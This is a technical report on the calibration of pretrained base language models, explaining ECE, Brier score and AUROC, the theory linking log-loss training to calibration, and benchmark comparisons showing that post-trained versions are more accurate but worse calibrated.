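# Calibration of Pretrained Base Language Models Across Subject Domains

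## What base models are and how calibration is measured

Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists developed most of the tools for measuring calibration, and machine-learning researchers widely adopted them after 2017.

Developers train a base language model to predict text, not to report how sure it is. The probabilities it gives to answers are a by-product of that training, yet on many tests they are close to the share of answers that are right. Whether this means that predicting text pulls a model toward the truth depends a good deal on what the tests measure.

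### Base models and post-trained models

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it outputs the probability that this token comes next. These probabilities add up to one. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

During pretraining, developers adjust the network on a very large body of text so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

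A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues the text it is given, so to get an answer from it, researchers write text that an answer would follow, such as a question and then the word "Answer:". They often put a few solved examples before the question, which makes it a few-shot prompt (a zero-shot prompt has none). A post-trained model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions or earn reward. Papers often call these "instruct" or "chat" models, and they include the familiar chatbots.

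Post-training shifts a model's probabilities for reasons that have little to do with predicting text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six recent base models with their post-trained versions on a multiple-choice test. In all six pairs, the post-trained version was more accurate but worse calibrated.

### Reading a confidence off a model

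Confidence, for a language model, is the probability it gives to an answer, and there is more than one way to extract it.

The simplest measure of confidence is the option-letter probability. The prompt labels all the options of a multiple-choice question with letters (the lettered format), and the model's confidence in an option is the probability it assigns to that option's letter as the next token.

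P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" when it is prompted with a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. This probability is used as the model's confidence in the answer.

Semantic confidence suits open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. A researcher samples many answers to one question, groups them by meaning and takes the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 samples per question in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

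### The definition, and the diagram that goes with it

A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ that occurs.}$$

A single answer can be calibrated only if its confidence is 0 or 1. A confidence of 0.7 is 0.3 too low if the answer is right and 0.7 too high if it is wrong. Calibration is therefore measured over a collection of answers, and the choice of collection matters. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to its answers in physics and in law, and 80% of the physics answers and 60% of the law answers are right. With equally many questions from each subject, the model looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled set, but its confidence is ten points too low in physics and ten points too high in law. Lane (2025), in *A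 comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, describes a variant of the usual chart designed solely to expose such cancellations.

Researchers usually plot calibration on a reliability diagram. Confidences rarely repeat exactly, so they sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and plot each group as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

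A reliability diagram can change greatly with the number of groups the predictions are sorted into. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 groups and got three drastically different diagrams. They propose an algorithm that chooses the groups itself, assuming that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Most studies of language models still use a fixed number of groups, usually ten.

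### Expected calibration error on ten answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. For each group, take the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence, then average these gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the number of answers altogether. Zero is perfect. Suppose a model has answered ten questions, with these results:

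| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.14. The model is overconfident in the upper two groups and underconfident in the lowest, but the ECE doesn't distinguish between these errors because it uses absolute values. The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If all ten answers are in one group, the average confidence is 0.66 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE drops to 0.06 although the model has not changed.

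Ten answers are also far too few to measure calibration reliably. A perfectly calibrated model that gave these same ten confidences would have an average ECE of about 0.19 by chance, because four answers at 0.9 cannot be exactly 90% correct. An ECE of 0.14 is therefore no evidence of miscalibration here. This effect shrinks with more data but never quite disappears. Lane points out that the same model's measured ECE falls as the number of test questions grows. A model will therefore tend to look worse calibrated on a subject with a hundred questions than on a benchmark with ten thousand.

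### Calibrated and ignorant

A predictor that assigns 25% to every option of every four-option question is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses no information from the questions. One option in four is correct, so exactly a quarter of the options given confidence 0.25 are right, and the ECE is zero.

The 25% predictor lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is commonly measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The six right and four wrong answers in the table above form 24 pairs. Counting 1 for each pair in which the right answer has higher confidence and half for each tie gives a total of 15, so the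 AUROC is 15/24, or 0.625. The 25% predictor ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

A model can also be badly calibrated even though its confidences perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. This would happen if it gave 0.02 to every right answer and 0.01 to every wrong one, for an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so rescaling them without changing their order does not affect it.

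A low ECE by itself is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. The results for base models are interesting because the models' confidences spread widely between 0 and 1 and still match the accuracy at each level.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, responds to both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

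$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The ten answers in the table score 0.246.

In 1973 the meteorologist A. H. Murphy split the score into three terms, and the split shows exactly how calibration and discrimination trade against each other. Write $\overline{\text{acc}}$ for the accuracy over all answers. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b-\overline{\text{acc}})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\overline{\text{acc}}\,(1-\overline{\text{acc}})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

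The calibration term, which meteorologists call "reliability" even though lower is better, is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups. It is subtracted because it is good to separate answers that are nearly all right from answers that are nearly all wrong. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall accuracy, so it does not depend on the model's confidences.

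For the ten answers, the terms are 0.021 − 0.015 + 0.240 = 0.246. Although the example model has some discrimination, its score is slightly worse than the 0.240 that comes from saying "60%" every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general rule that a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration term. Replacing 0.9 with 0.75, and both 0.6 and 0.3 with 0.5, reduces the calibration term to zero and the score to 0.225, while the AUROC stays at 0.625. Relabelling confidences in this way can often fix calibration after the fact, but it cannot add resolution.

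When every option counts as a separate forecast, the 25% predictor's calibration and resolution terms are both zero, so its score equals the uncertainty term, 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

The formula is exact only when all answers in a group share one confidence, as they do in the table. With continuous confidences, it holds only approximately, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note. Giving each distinct confidence its own group does not help, because with one answer per group the resolution cancels the uncertainty and the calibration term equals the whole score. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) writes the split without groups, with the variance of the outcomes as the uncertainty and the variance of the true accuracy across confidence levels as the resolution. That version is always exact, but using it requires estimating the true accuracy at each level, which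 again raises the problem of how to group the answers.

The Brier score is also strictly proper: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probabilities she believes. ECE is not strictly proper, as the 25% predictor shows. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same three kinds of term. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is a strictly proper score, so a base model's training loss includes a term that penalizes miscalibration, at least in its token predictions.

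### Why published ECE figures often do not compare

Two papers can report an ECE for the same model on the same questions and get different numbers without either making a mistake.

Measuring calibration requires choosing which answers to count. Many papers count only the option with the highest confidence, while others count every option. Suppose that on every four-option question a model gives 0.7 to one option and 0.1 to each of the rest, and that its top option is right half the time. Counting only the top options, the ECE is 0.2. Counting all options, the top ones are a quarter of the data and still off by 0.2, while the others are right one time in six and off by about 0.07, so the ECE is 0.1. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic that much later work builds on, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) use all options for their calibration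 charts but only the top option for their ECE. They note that using only the top option makes the ECE larger, so an ECE calculated from their charts will be smaller than the one they report.

The next choice is whether to group answers into confidence ranges of equal width, with boundaries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, or into groups with equal numbers of answers. When a model is sure of most of its answers, few fall into the low equal-width groups, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy there are erratic. Equally filled groups avoid this, but they span a wide range of confidences where answers are scarce. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) tested both methods in simulations based on image classifiers and found that equally filled groups gave estimates consistently closer to the true error. For language models, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured differences of up to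 0.037 between the two methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, when the models' confidences lay on a scale from 0 to 100. The largest difference is nearly as large as the entire ECE of 0.040 for the best-calibrated base model in the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

A tiny change in one confidence can move an answer into a different group and make the ECE jump. Some researchers therefore smooth the ECE by replacing the groups with a sliding weighted average, whose width they must choose. Nakkiran and colleagues fixed it at 0.05 to keep their figures roughly in line with an ordinary ECE whose groups are 0.05 wide. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) instead adds random noise to the model's scores and proves that the estimate of this smoothed error converges as the number of answers grows.

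Five language-model studies illustrate how conventions for measuring calibration vary. Two of them have not yet been introduced in this report. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked calibration through the stages of training, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) is a broad benchmark suite.

| Study | Answers counted in ECE | Grouping |
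|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | top option | 10 equally filled groups |
| Zhu and colleagues | top option | 10 equal-width groups |
| *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* | top option | equally filled groups |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | all four options | 10 equal-width groups |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | most common sampled meaning | smoothed, width 0.05 |

ECE also depends on how the model's confidence is read out. Using the same test and formula, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got an ECE of 0.066 from option letters and 0.191 from P(True) for the smaller of their two Llama base models, while P(True) gave the lower ECE for the larger one. Comparisons within one study, where only the model or the subject changes, are therefore much more informative than comparisons of ECE across studies. Interpreting a Brier score depends on the question format and how the score is averaged.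 A score of 0.19 is no better than assigning 25% to every option when it is averaged over four options, but it is clearly better than the 0.25 scored by a constant 50% on an equal mix of true and false statements.

### What "correct" means, and truth bias

All of these measures compare a model's confidence with an answer key, the list of answers that a benchmark counts as correct. People wrote both the key and the training text, and Kadavath and colleagues concede that their analysis does not separate "the truth" from "what humans say".

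Truth bias is a stronger property than agreement with an answer key. A model has a truth bias if it tends to give true answers more probability than their frequency in the training text accounts for. A frequency-matching model instead gives each answer the probability with which it appears in that text. Suppose 70% of the passages in a training corpus that name the capital of Australia say Canberra and 30% say Sydney. A frequency-matching model would give Canberra a probability of 0.7. A model would have a truth bias if it gave Canberra 0.85 and also gave true answers extra probability on other questions, whether those answers were common or rare in the text.

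## Theory: why predicting text should produce calibrated probabilities

Correcting a model's miscalibration would lower its loss, and training is a search for lower loss. Most theoretical accounts of calibration in base models start from this fact. The difficulty is showing that training finds this improvement, and that it does so in every subject.

### What miscalibration costs

Suppose a model gives 70% to its top answer on a large set of questions, and that answer is right on 60% of them. "Right" means only that the answer is the one that actually follows the question in the text. Counting just whether the top answer was right, the average loss per question is

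$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

Now let the model lower its top answer to 60% and share the freed ten points among the other answers, in proportion to what they already had. The loss becomes

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

The change raises the loss by 0.154 on each question where the top answer was right and lowers it by 0.288 on each question where it was wrong, for an average reduction of 0.023. The number of wrong options per question doesn't matter, because the probability of each one grows by the same factor of 4/3. Cutting the confidence further, to 50%, would raise the loss again, to 0.693.

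The reduction in loss from correcting miscalibration shrinks quickly as confidence approaches accuracy. If the 70% answers were right 65% of the time, correcting them would lower the loss by only 0.006, about a quarter as much as when the error was twice as large. Training therefore corrects large calibration errors much more strongly than small ones, so the argument gives reason to expect only rough calibration.

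*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same pressure as a slope. The paper takes all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, and defines δ as the difference between the total probability the model gives this set and the set's share of the training distribution. If the probabilities in the set are multiplied by a factor *s* and everything is rescaled to add up to one, the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ, up to sign, when *s* is 1. Rescaling can therefore always lower the loss of a model with a nonzero δ. If the set is the top answers above, δ is 0.1, and the factor that brings 70% down to 60% is about 0.64. Like ECE, δ can be zero for a model without any knowledge, and it is a much weaker check than ECE because it uses a single threshold. The paper uses δ mainly in a theorem about errors on rare facts.

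### When minimizing the loss is not enough

Log loss is strictly proper, which means that predicting the true probabilities gives a lower expected loss than any other prediction. But training searches only the predictors that the model's architecture can express, and the best of these may be miscalibrated.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data in two classes. The classes are equally common, with class 0 spread evenly from −3 to 1 on a line and class 1 from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve cannot match these steps. The curve with the lowest loss gives a probability of about 0.79 at position 0.9, where the true probability is 0.5, and more data would not help. Lane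 cites a related result that logistic regression is inherently overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters.

One could repair the curve afterwards by replacing each output with the share of class 1 among the points that receive it. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs lowers the expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, a share *v* of the points with output *v* are in class 1, so no other single output for those points gives a lower expected loss. If it is not calibrated, replacing *v* with the actual share lowers the loss.

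Calibration requires only "local" optimality, meaning that no relabelling of the predictor's outputs can lower its loss. This is a much weaker requirement than having the lowest possible loss. The predictor that gives 25% to every option meets the weaker requirement despite having a high loss.

The result also has an approximate version, restricted to remappings that change gradually with the model's output. With squared loss, the square of a smoothed calibration error is at most the amount by which such a remapping could reduce the loss. For example, if a model gives 0.7 on every question and is right on 60% of them, changing its output to 0.6 reduces the loss by 0.01, which equals the square of its calibration error of 0.1.

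Błasiok and colleagues offer a heuristic reason why a deep network should be locally optimal when logistic regression is not. A few extra layers can compute a simple remapping of the outputs, so if one would noticeably lower the loss, a well-trained network should already have learned it. They prove this for an idealized kind of training that finds the global minimum of the loss plus a complexity penalty, provided that remapping the outputs adds little to the penalty. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) builds on the same link between calibration and remapping for models trained with a penalty on large parameters. Neither result covers how developers actually train language models.

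### Why image classifiers are often overconfident

Developers also train image classifiers on the log loss, yet many of these classifiers are badly overconfident. This happens because lowering the loss on the training data does not guarantee local optimality on new data, which calibration on new data requires.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The average confidence of a five-layer network from an earlier generation closely matched its accuracy, but a 110-layer network's average confidence was far above its accuracy. Late in training, a 110-layer network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the same images got worse.

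Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower its training loss only by becoming more confident. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) notes that the training loss reaches its minimum only when every training image gets a probability of 1 for its correct class, which would require infinitely large weights. If all the answers are right, raising confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the average loss by 0.095. If only 73% are right, as on the test images, the same change raises the average loss by about 0.55, because the loss on each wrong answer grows by 2.3.

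Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, isolated the effect of repeating data. They trained networks to tell cars from trucks in synthetic images, using either the same 10,000 images 100 times or a million images once each. In both cases, confidence matched accuracy on the training images across several architectures. When the networks trained on fresh data, their ECE on new images stayed at about 0.05 or less, even while they still made many errors. When they trained on repeated images, it climbed until it was close to the error rate. Between training images and new ones, calibration error never rose by more than the error rate did. Carrell and colleagues note that this empirical regularity does not hold universally.

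Pretraining a language model is much closer to the fresh-data case, since many models see most of their text only once. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often train past that point. If this explanation is right, a language model trained for many passes over a small corpus should become overconfident too.

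The calibration of image classifiers has also changed since 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found newer classifiers among the best calibrated, especially those that do not use convolutions. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the improvement. Some later models are underconfident. One example in *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) is ConvNeXt, which had 86.2% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs and an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all the confidences with a single number, cut the ECE to 0.016. ConvNeXt was more than able to compute such a correction but had not learned it, perhaps because of heavy regularization during training. This shows that a large network does not become locally optimal automatically.

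### From tokens to meanings

The argument so far applies most directly to option-letter probabilities. With open questions, the probability of an answer is spread over many strings of tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple extended the argument to open questions in November 2025.

Their starting point is a function *B* that takes a question and an answer string and returns a class. To study meanings, one chooses a *B* that puts all phrasings of an answer in the same class. The model's probability for a class is the total probability of all the strings in it. Write $k^*$ for the class with the highest total on question $x$, and $c(x)$ for that total. The model is *B*-confidence-calibrated if

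$$P\bigl(B(x,y)=k^* \mid c(x)=p\bigr)=p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ that occurs,}$$

where $y$ is the reference answer. In words, when the top class has 70% of the probability, the reference answer falls in that class 70% of the time. Any *B* is allowed, and a model may be calibrated for one choice and not for another. Semantic confidence is an estimate of $c(x)$ from samples, with a *B* that groups answers by meaning.

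The definition covers only the top class. Full calibration would require the whole list of class probabilities to match how often each class occurs among the cases given that list. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this too strong to hold in general, because with many classes there are far too many possible lists to learn a correction for each.

To lower its confidence in a meaning, a model must take probability away from every string that expresses it. The authors describe such changes with exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each string $z$ by $e^{w(z)}$ and rescales:

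$$\tilde p(z\mid x)=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,e^{w(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid x)\,e^{w(z')}}$$

The tilts considered here treat all strings in the top class alike and leave the others unchanged before rescaling. Their size may depend only on the model's confidence, so $w(z)=\tau(c(x))$ inside the top class and 0 outside it, where $\tau$ is any function with values between −1 and 1. For example, setting $\tau(0.7)=-0.44$ lowers a confidence of 70% to 60%. It multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by 0.64, which brings the class's total down to 0.45. The other strings still add up to 0.30, and dividing both totals by their sum of 0.75 gives 0.6 and 0.4. Different phrasings of the same answer keep their relative probabilities. If these answers are right 60% of the time, the loss on whole answers falls by the same 0.023 as before.

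The central theorem is that a model is perfectly *B*-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no tilt in this family lowers its expected loss on that set. The proof uses the slope of the loss at zero tilt, which is the average of confidence minus correctness, weighted by $\tau$. Since $\tau$ can single out any level of confidence, the slope is zero for every tilt only if confidence equals accuracy at every level. The loss is convex in the log-probabilities, so if the slope is zero, larger tilts cannot lower the loss either. The theorem also has an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if no tilt lowers its loss by much.

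### Why the model must predict its own answers

The theorem holds for any model, trained or not. Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps to conclude that real base models are calibrated, and they have not fully proved either.

The theory depends on the assumption that no easily learned tilt of a base model's probabilities would reduce its loss any further. A tilt counts as easily learned if, for instance, the model could be taught it by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The assumption is plausible because the model doesn't have to be anywhere near the best possible. The best theoretical support comes from *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), but its theorem is about the best network of a given size, not the network that training finds.

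The other step is to establish which tilts are easy to learn. A tilt changes the probabilities of whole answers, whereas a language model produces one token at a time. It must start adjusting at the first token, before it has settled on an answer. The paper derives the adjustment:

$$\tilde p(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\;\propto\;p(z_i\mid x,z_{<i})\,\bigl[1+(e^{\tau(c(x))}-1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

Here $z_i$ is a candidate for the next token, $z_{<i}$ is the answer so far, and $g_i$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the top class if that token comes next.

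Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra a probability of 70% and Sydney 30%. It begins its answer with "Canberra" 35% of the time, "Sydney" 15% of the time and "The" 50% of the time, and 70% of the answers that begin with "The" go on to name Canberra. To lower Canberra's total probability to 60%, the model must multiply the probability of opening with "Canberra" by 0.64 and with "The" by 0.75, leave "Sydney" unchanged, and then rescale all three to sum to 100%. The openings then have probabilities of 30% for "Canberra", 20% for "Sydney" and 50% for "The". The model must also lower the probability of Canberra after "The capital is" from 70% to 60%, which makes Canberra's total probability 30% + 50% × 60% = 60%.

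None of this requires the model to have the correct answer, but the model must predict how its own answers will be distributed before it generates the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these predictions are available, a small circuit added to the model can compute the tilt. Training may not find such a circuit, so this step is also partly conjecture.

Research on longer texts suggests that the need to look ahead is an obstacle to calibration. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared base models' average log penalty on their own generated text (the entropy) with their average log penalty on human text. In a calibrated model the two would be equal. Models of up to about 70 billion parameters, from four families, continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The penalty on human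 text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the penalty on generated text kept growing. A model is trained only on continuing human text, but when it generates, it continues its own text, where one odd token can disrupt everything after it.

Larger models did little better on articles and stories, though they improved moderately on code. Cao and colleagues estimate that, at a typical rate of improvement for ordinary text, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. A correction that does not raise the log loss exists in theory, but computing it directly means summing over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues prove that a feasible procedure could make the correction if it had accurate predictions of the entropy of the text still to come. Pretraining thus leaves this miscalibration in place where correcting it would require predicting a good deal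 about later text, which is much less necessary for short factual answers.

### What the theory predicts

From these steps, Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a base model will be calibrated over meanings whenever it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Researchers can check this condition without an answer key by training an adapter to output that distribution and measuring its error.

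For ordinary factual questions the condition should usually hold, so base models should be calibrated on them whether they answer in one word or in a full sentence. The argument doesn't depend directly on the size of the model. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, should be able to break calibration, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, which is why it writes out the steps.

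Post-training can break calibration for a different reason. Reinforcement learning and other methods that optimize for preferred answers do not minimize a proper loss, so the theory no longer gives a reason to expect calibration. It also does not predict that post-trained models must be miscalibrated, or in which direction they will err. The theory still applies to further training on example answers with the ordinary log loss. The paper acknowledges that others had made versions of these predictions, and it tests all of them by repeated sampling on trivia and mathematics questions.

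### Calibration subject by subject

Pretraining minimizes an average over all the training text, in which opposite errors can cancel. Take again the model that gives 70% in both physics and law but is right 80% and 60% of the time. With equally many questions in each subject, its average loss is 0.611. No adjustment that treats all the 70% answers alike can lower this loss, because together they are right 70% of the time. If the model moves to 80% in physics and 60% in law, its loss falls to 0.587. Training therefore favors calibration within each subject, but only a model that can tell the subjects apart can lower its loss this way.

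The theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues connects calibration on a set of questions with the loss on that same set. Because no model is pretrained on one trivia benchmark alone, the researchers have to assume that the model is locally optimal on each test distribution separately, which they consider plausible if the test resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. They also sketch a more careful version, in which a model is calibrated on two parts of its training distribution at once if and only if no tilt lowers its overall loss, including tilts that depend on which part a question comes from. So the model should be able to predict its own answers and also recognize the kind of question. The researchers expect recognition to be easy for their own tests, which differ plainly from one another. It is less obvious that a model can distinguish two neighbouring fields of medicine in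 which its reliability differs.

Multicalibration means calibration within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Fairness researchers developed the idea to protect groups of people, but the groups can also be subject areas. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses medicine as an example. If medicine is one of the groups, predicted scores should be trustworthy on average across medical questions.

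Błasiok and colleagues ask when minimizing the loss produces multicalibration by itself. Suppose a network is miscalibrated on a group of cases that a second, smaller network can identify. Joining the two gives a slightly larger network that corrects the error and has a lower loss. If networks of that larger size can't do much better than the best ones of the original size, then the miscalibrated network was not among the best of its size. The lowest achievable loss never rises as networks grow, and it cannot fall below zero, so it can drop sharply at only a limited number of sizes. At all other sizes, every network that minimizes the loss is calibrated, within some tolerance, on every group that a network of the smaller size can identify.

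That tolerance is much less strict for small groups, because it applies to the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the group multiplied by the group's share of the data. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore limits the gap to ten percentage points for a subject that makes up a tenth of the data, but allows any gap for one that makes up a hundredth. Dividing the tolerance by ten multiplies the possible number of exceptional sizes by a hundred. Błasiok and colleagues also stress that their theorem does not apply to any particular training algorithm, and warn against concluding that "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks".

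This theory predicts that calibration will be best in subjects that are common in the training text and easy to recognize from the question. It gives less reason to expect good calibration in rare subjects, or on questions that look like familiar ones but have different answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Nakkiran and colleagues exempt TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, as too unlike the training distribution. The exemption is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Without an independent measure of how closely a test resembles the training text, one could explain away poor calibration in almost any subject the same way.

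## Multiple-choice benchmarks and the effect of question format

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest way to check the theory. When the options are lettered, the whole answer is one token, so the model doesn't have to anticipate later tokens, and a single prediction gives its confidence in every option. Most published figures pool many subjects, so overconfidence in some can cancel out underconfidence in others, but these figures are the most direct evidence that base models are calibrated.

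The same model can look well or badly calibrated on the same questions, depending on how the prompt presents the options and which of the model's output probabilities the researcher uses.

### The first large measurements

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The questions came from every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and from other benchmarks including MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long passages) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). All prompts used the lettered format.

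The largest model's points lay close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram on all of these tests. In almost all cases, larger models had lower ECE, and including five solved examples in the prompt lowered it further.

A model can be well calibrated even when it gets many questions wrong. The LogiQA puzzles were hard even for the largest model, yet it was well calibrated on them, so its confidence must have been low where its accuracy was low. Kadavath and colleagues also found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-Bench tasks.

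OpenAI (2023) reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the base version of GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 on a subset of MMLU. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning, the ECE was 0.074. OpenAI counted all four options of each question, which tends to lower the ECE. Outside researchers could not download either version, and later comparisons use models whose weights are public.

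### Base and post-trained models side by side

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues published one such comparison, covering three families of open models in two sizes each. They gave MMLU questions to each base model and its post-trained version, and counted all four answer options. The post-trained figures below are for models prompted in their usual chat format.

| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Base: Brier | Post-trained: accuracy | Post-trained: ECE | Post-trained: Brier |
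|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 | 69.1% | 0.167 | 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 | 79.3% | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.171 | 73.0% | 0.242 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 | 83.2% | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 | 58.1% | 0.421 | 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.142 | 74.5% | 0.245 | 0.245 |

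Comparing each base model with its post-trained version is useful because the two share an architecture, a size, a pretraining run and a set of test questions. These shared factors can't be enough to make a model calibrated, since the post-trained models are not calibrated. The base models' low ECE therefore depends on their having had no training after pretraining.

The chat format accounts for little of the difference in ECE between the base and post-trained models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also gave the post-trained models the plain prompt they had used for the base models. With that prompt, the post-trained models' ECE was on average 0.131 higher than the base models', and switching to the chat format added another 0.027.

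Small differences between the base models are hardly worth interpreting. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the full results are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test used only 285 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, five for each subject. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.02 by chance. Most of the increases in ECE after post-training are far too large to be due to chance. But the table gives little support for the 2022 finding that larger models are better calibrated, because the larger model has a slightly lower ECE in the Llama and Qwen families and a higher one in the Gemma family.

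The Brier scores show that a model can have a low ECE without predicting answers well. The smaller Gemma base model has an ordinary ECE of 0.062, but its Brier score of 0.197 is slightly worse than the 0.1875 it would get by assigning every option a probability of 25%.

### How post-training distorts the probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at a model that Anthropic had post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It was badly calibrated, but adjusting its probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on three different tests. A temperature $T$ changes the probability $p_k$ of each option to

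$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a model gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the other three, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to about 68% and 11%. The ranking of the options stays the same, so accuracy does too. The same temperature worked on three tests, which suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made the model's probabilities too extreme without scrambling them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature could undo.

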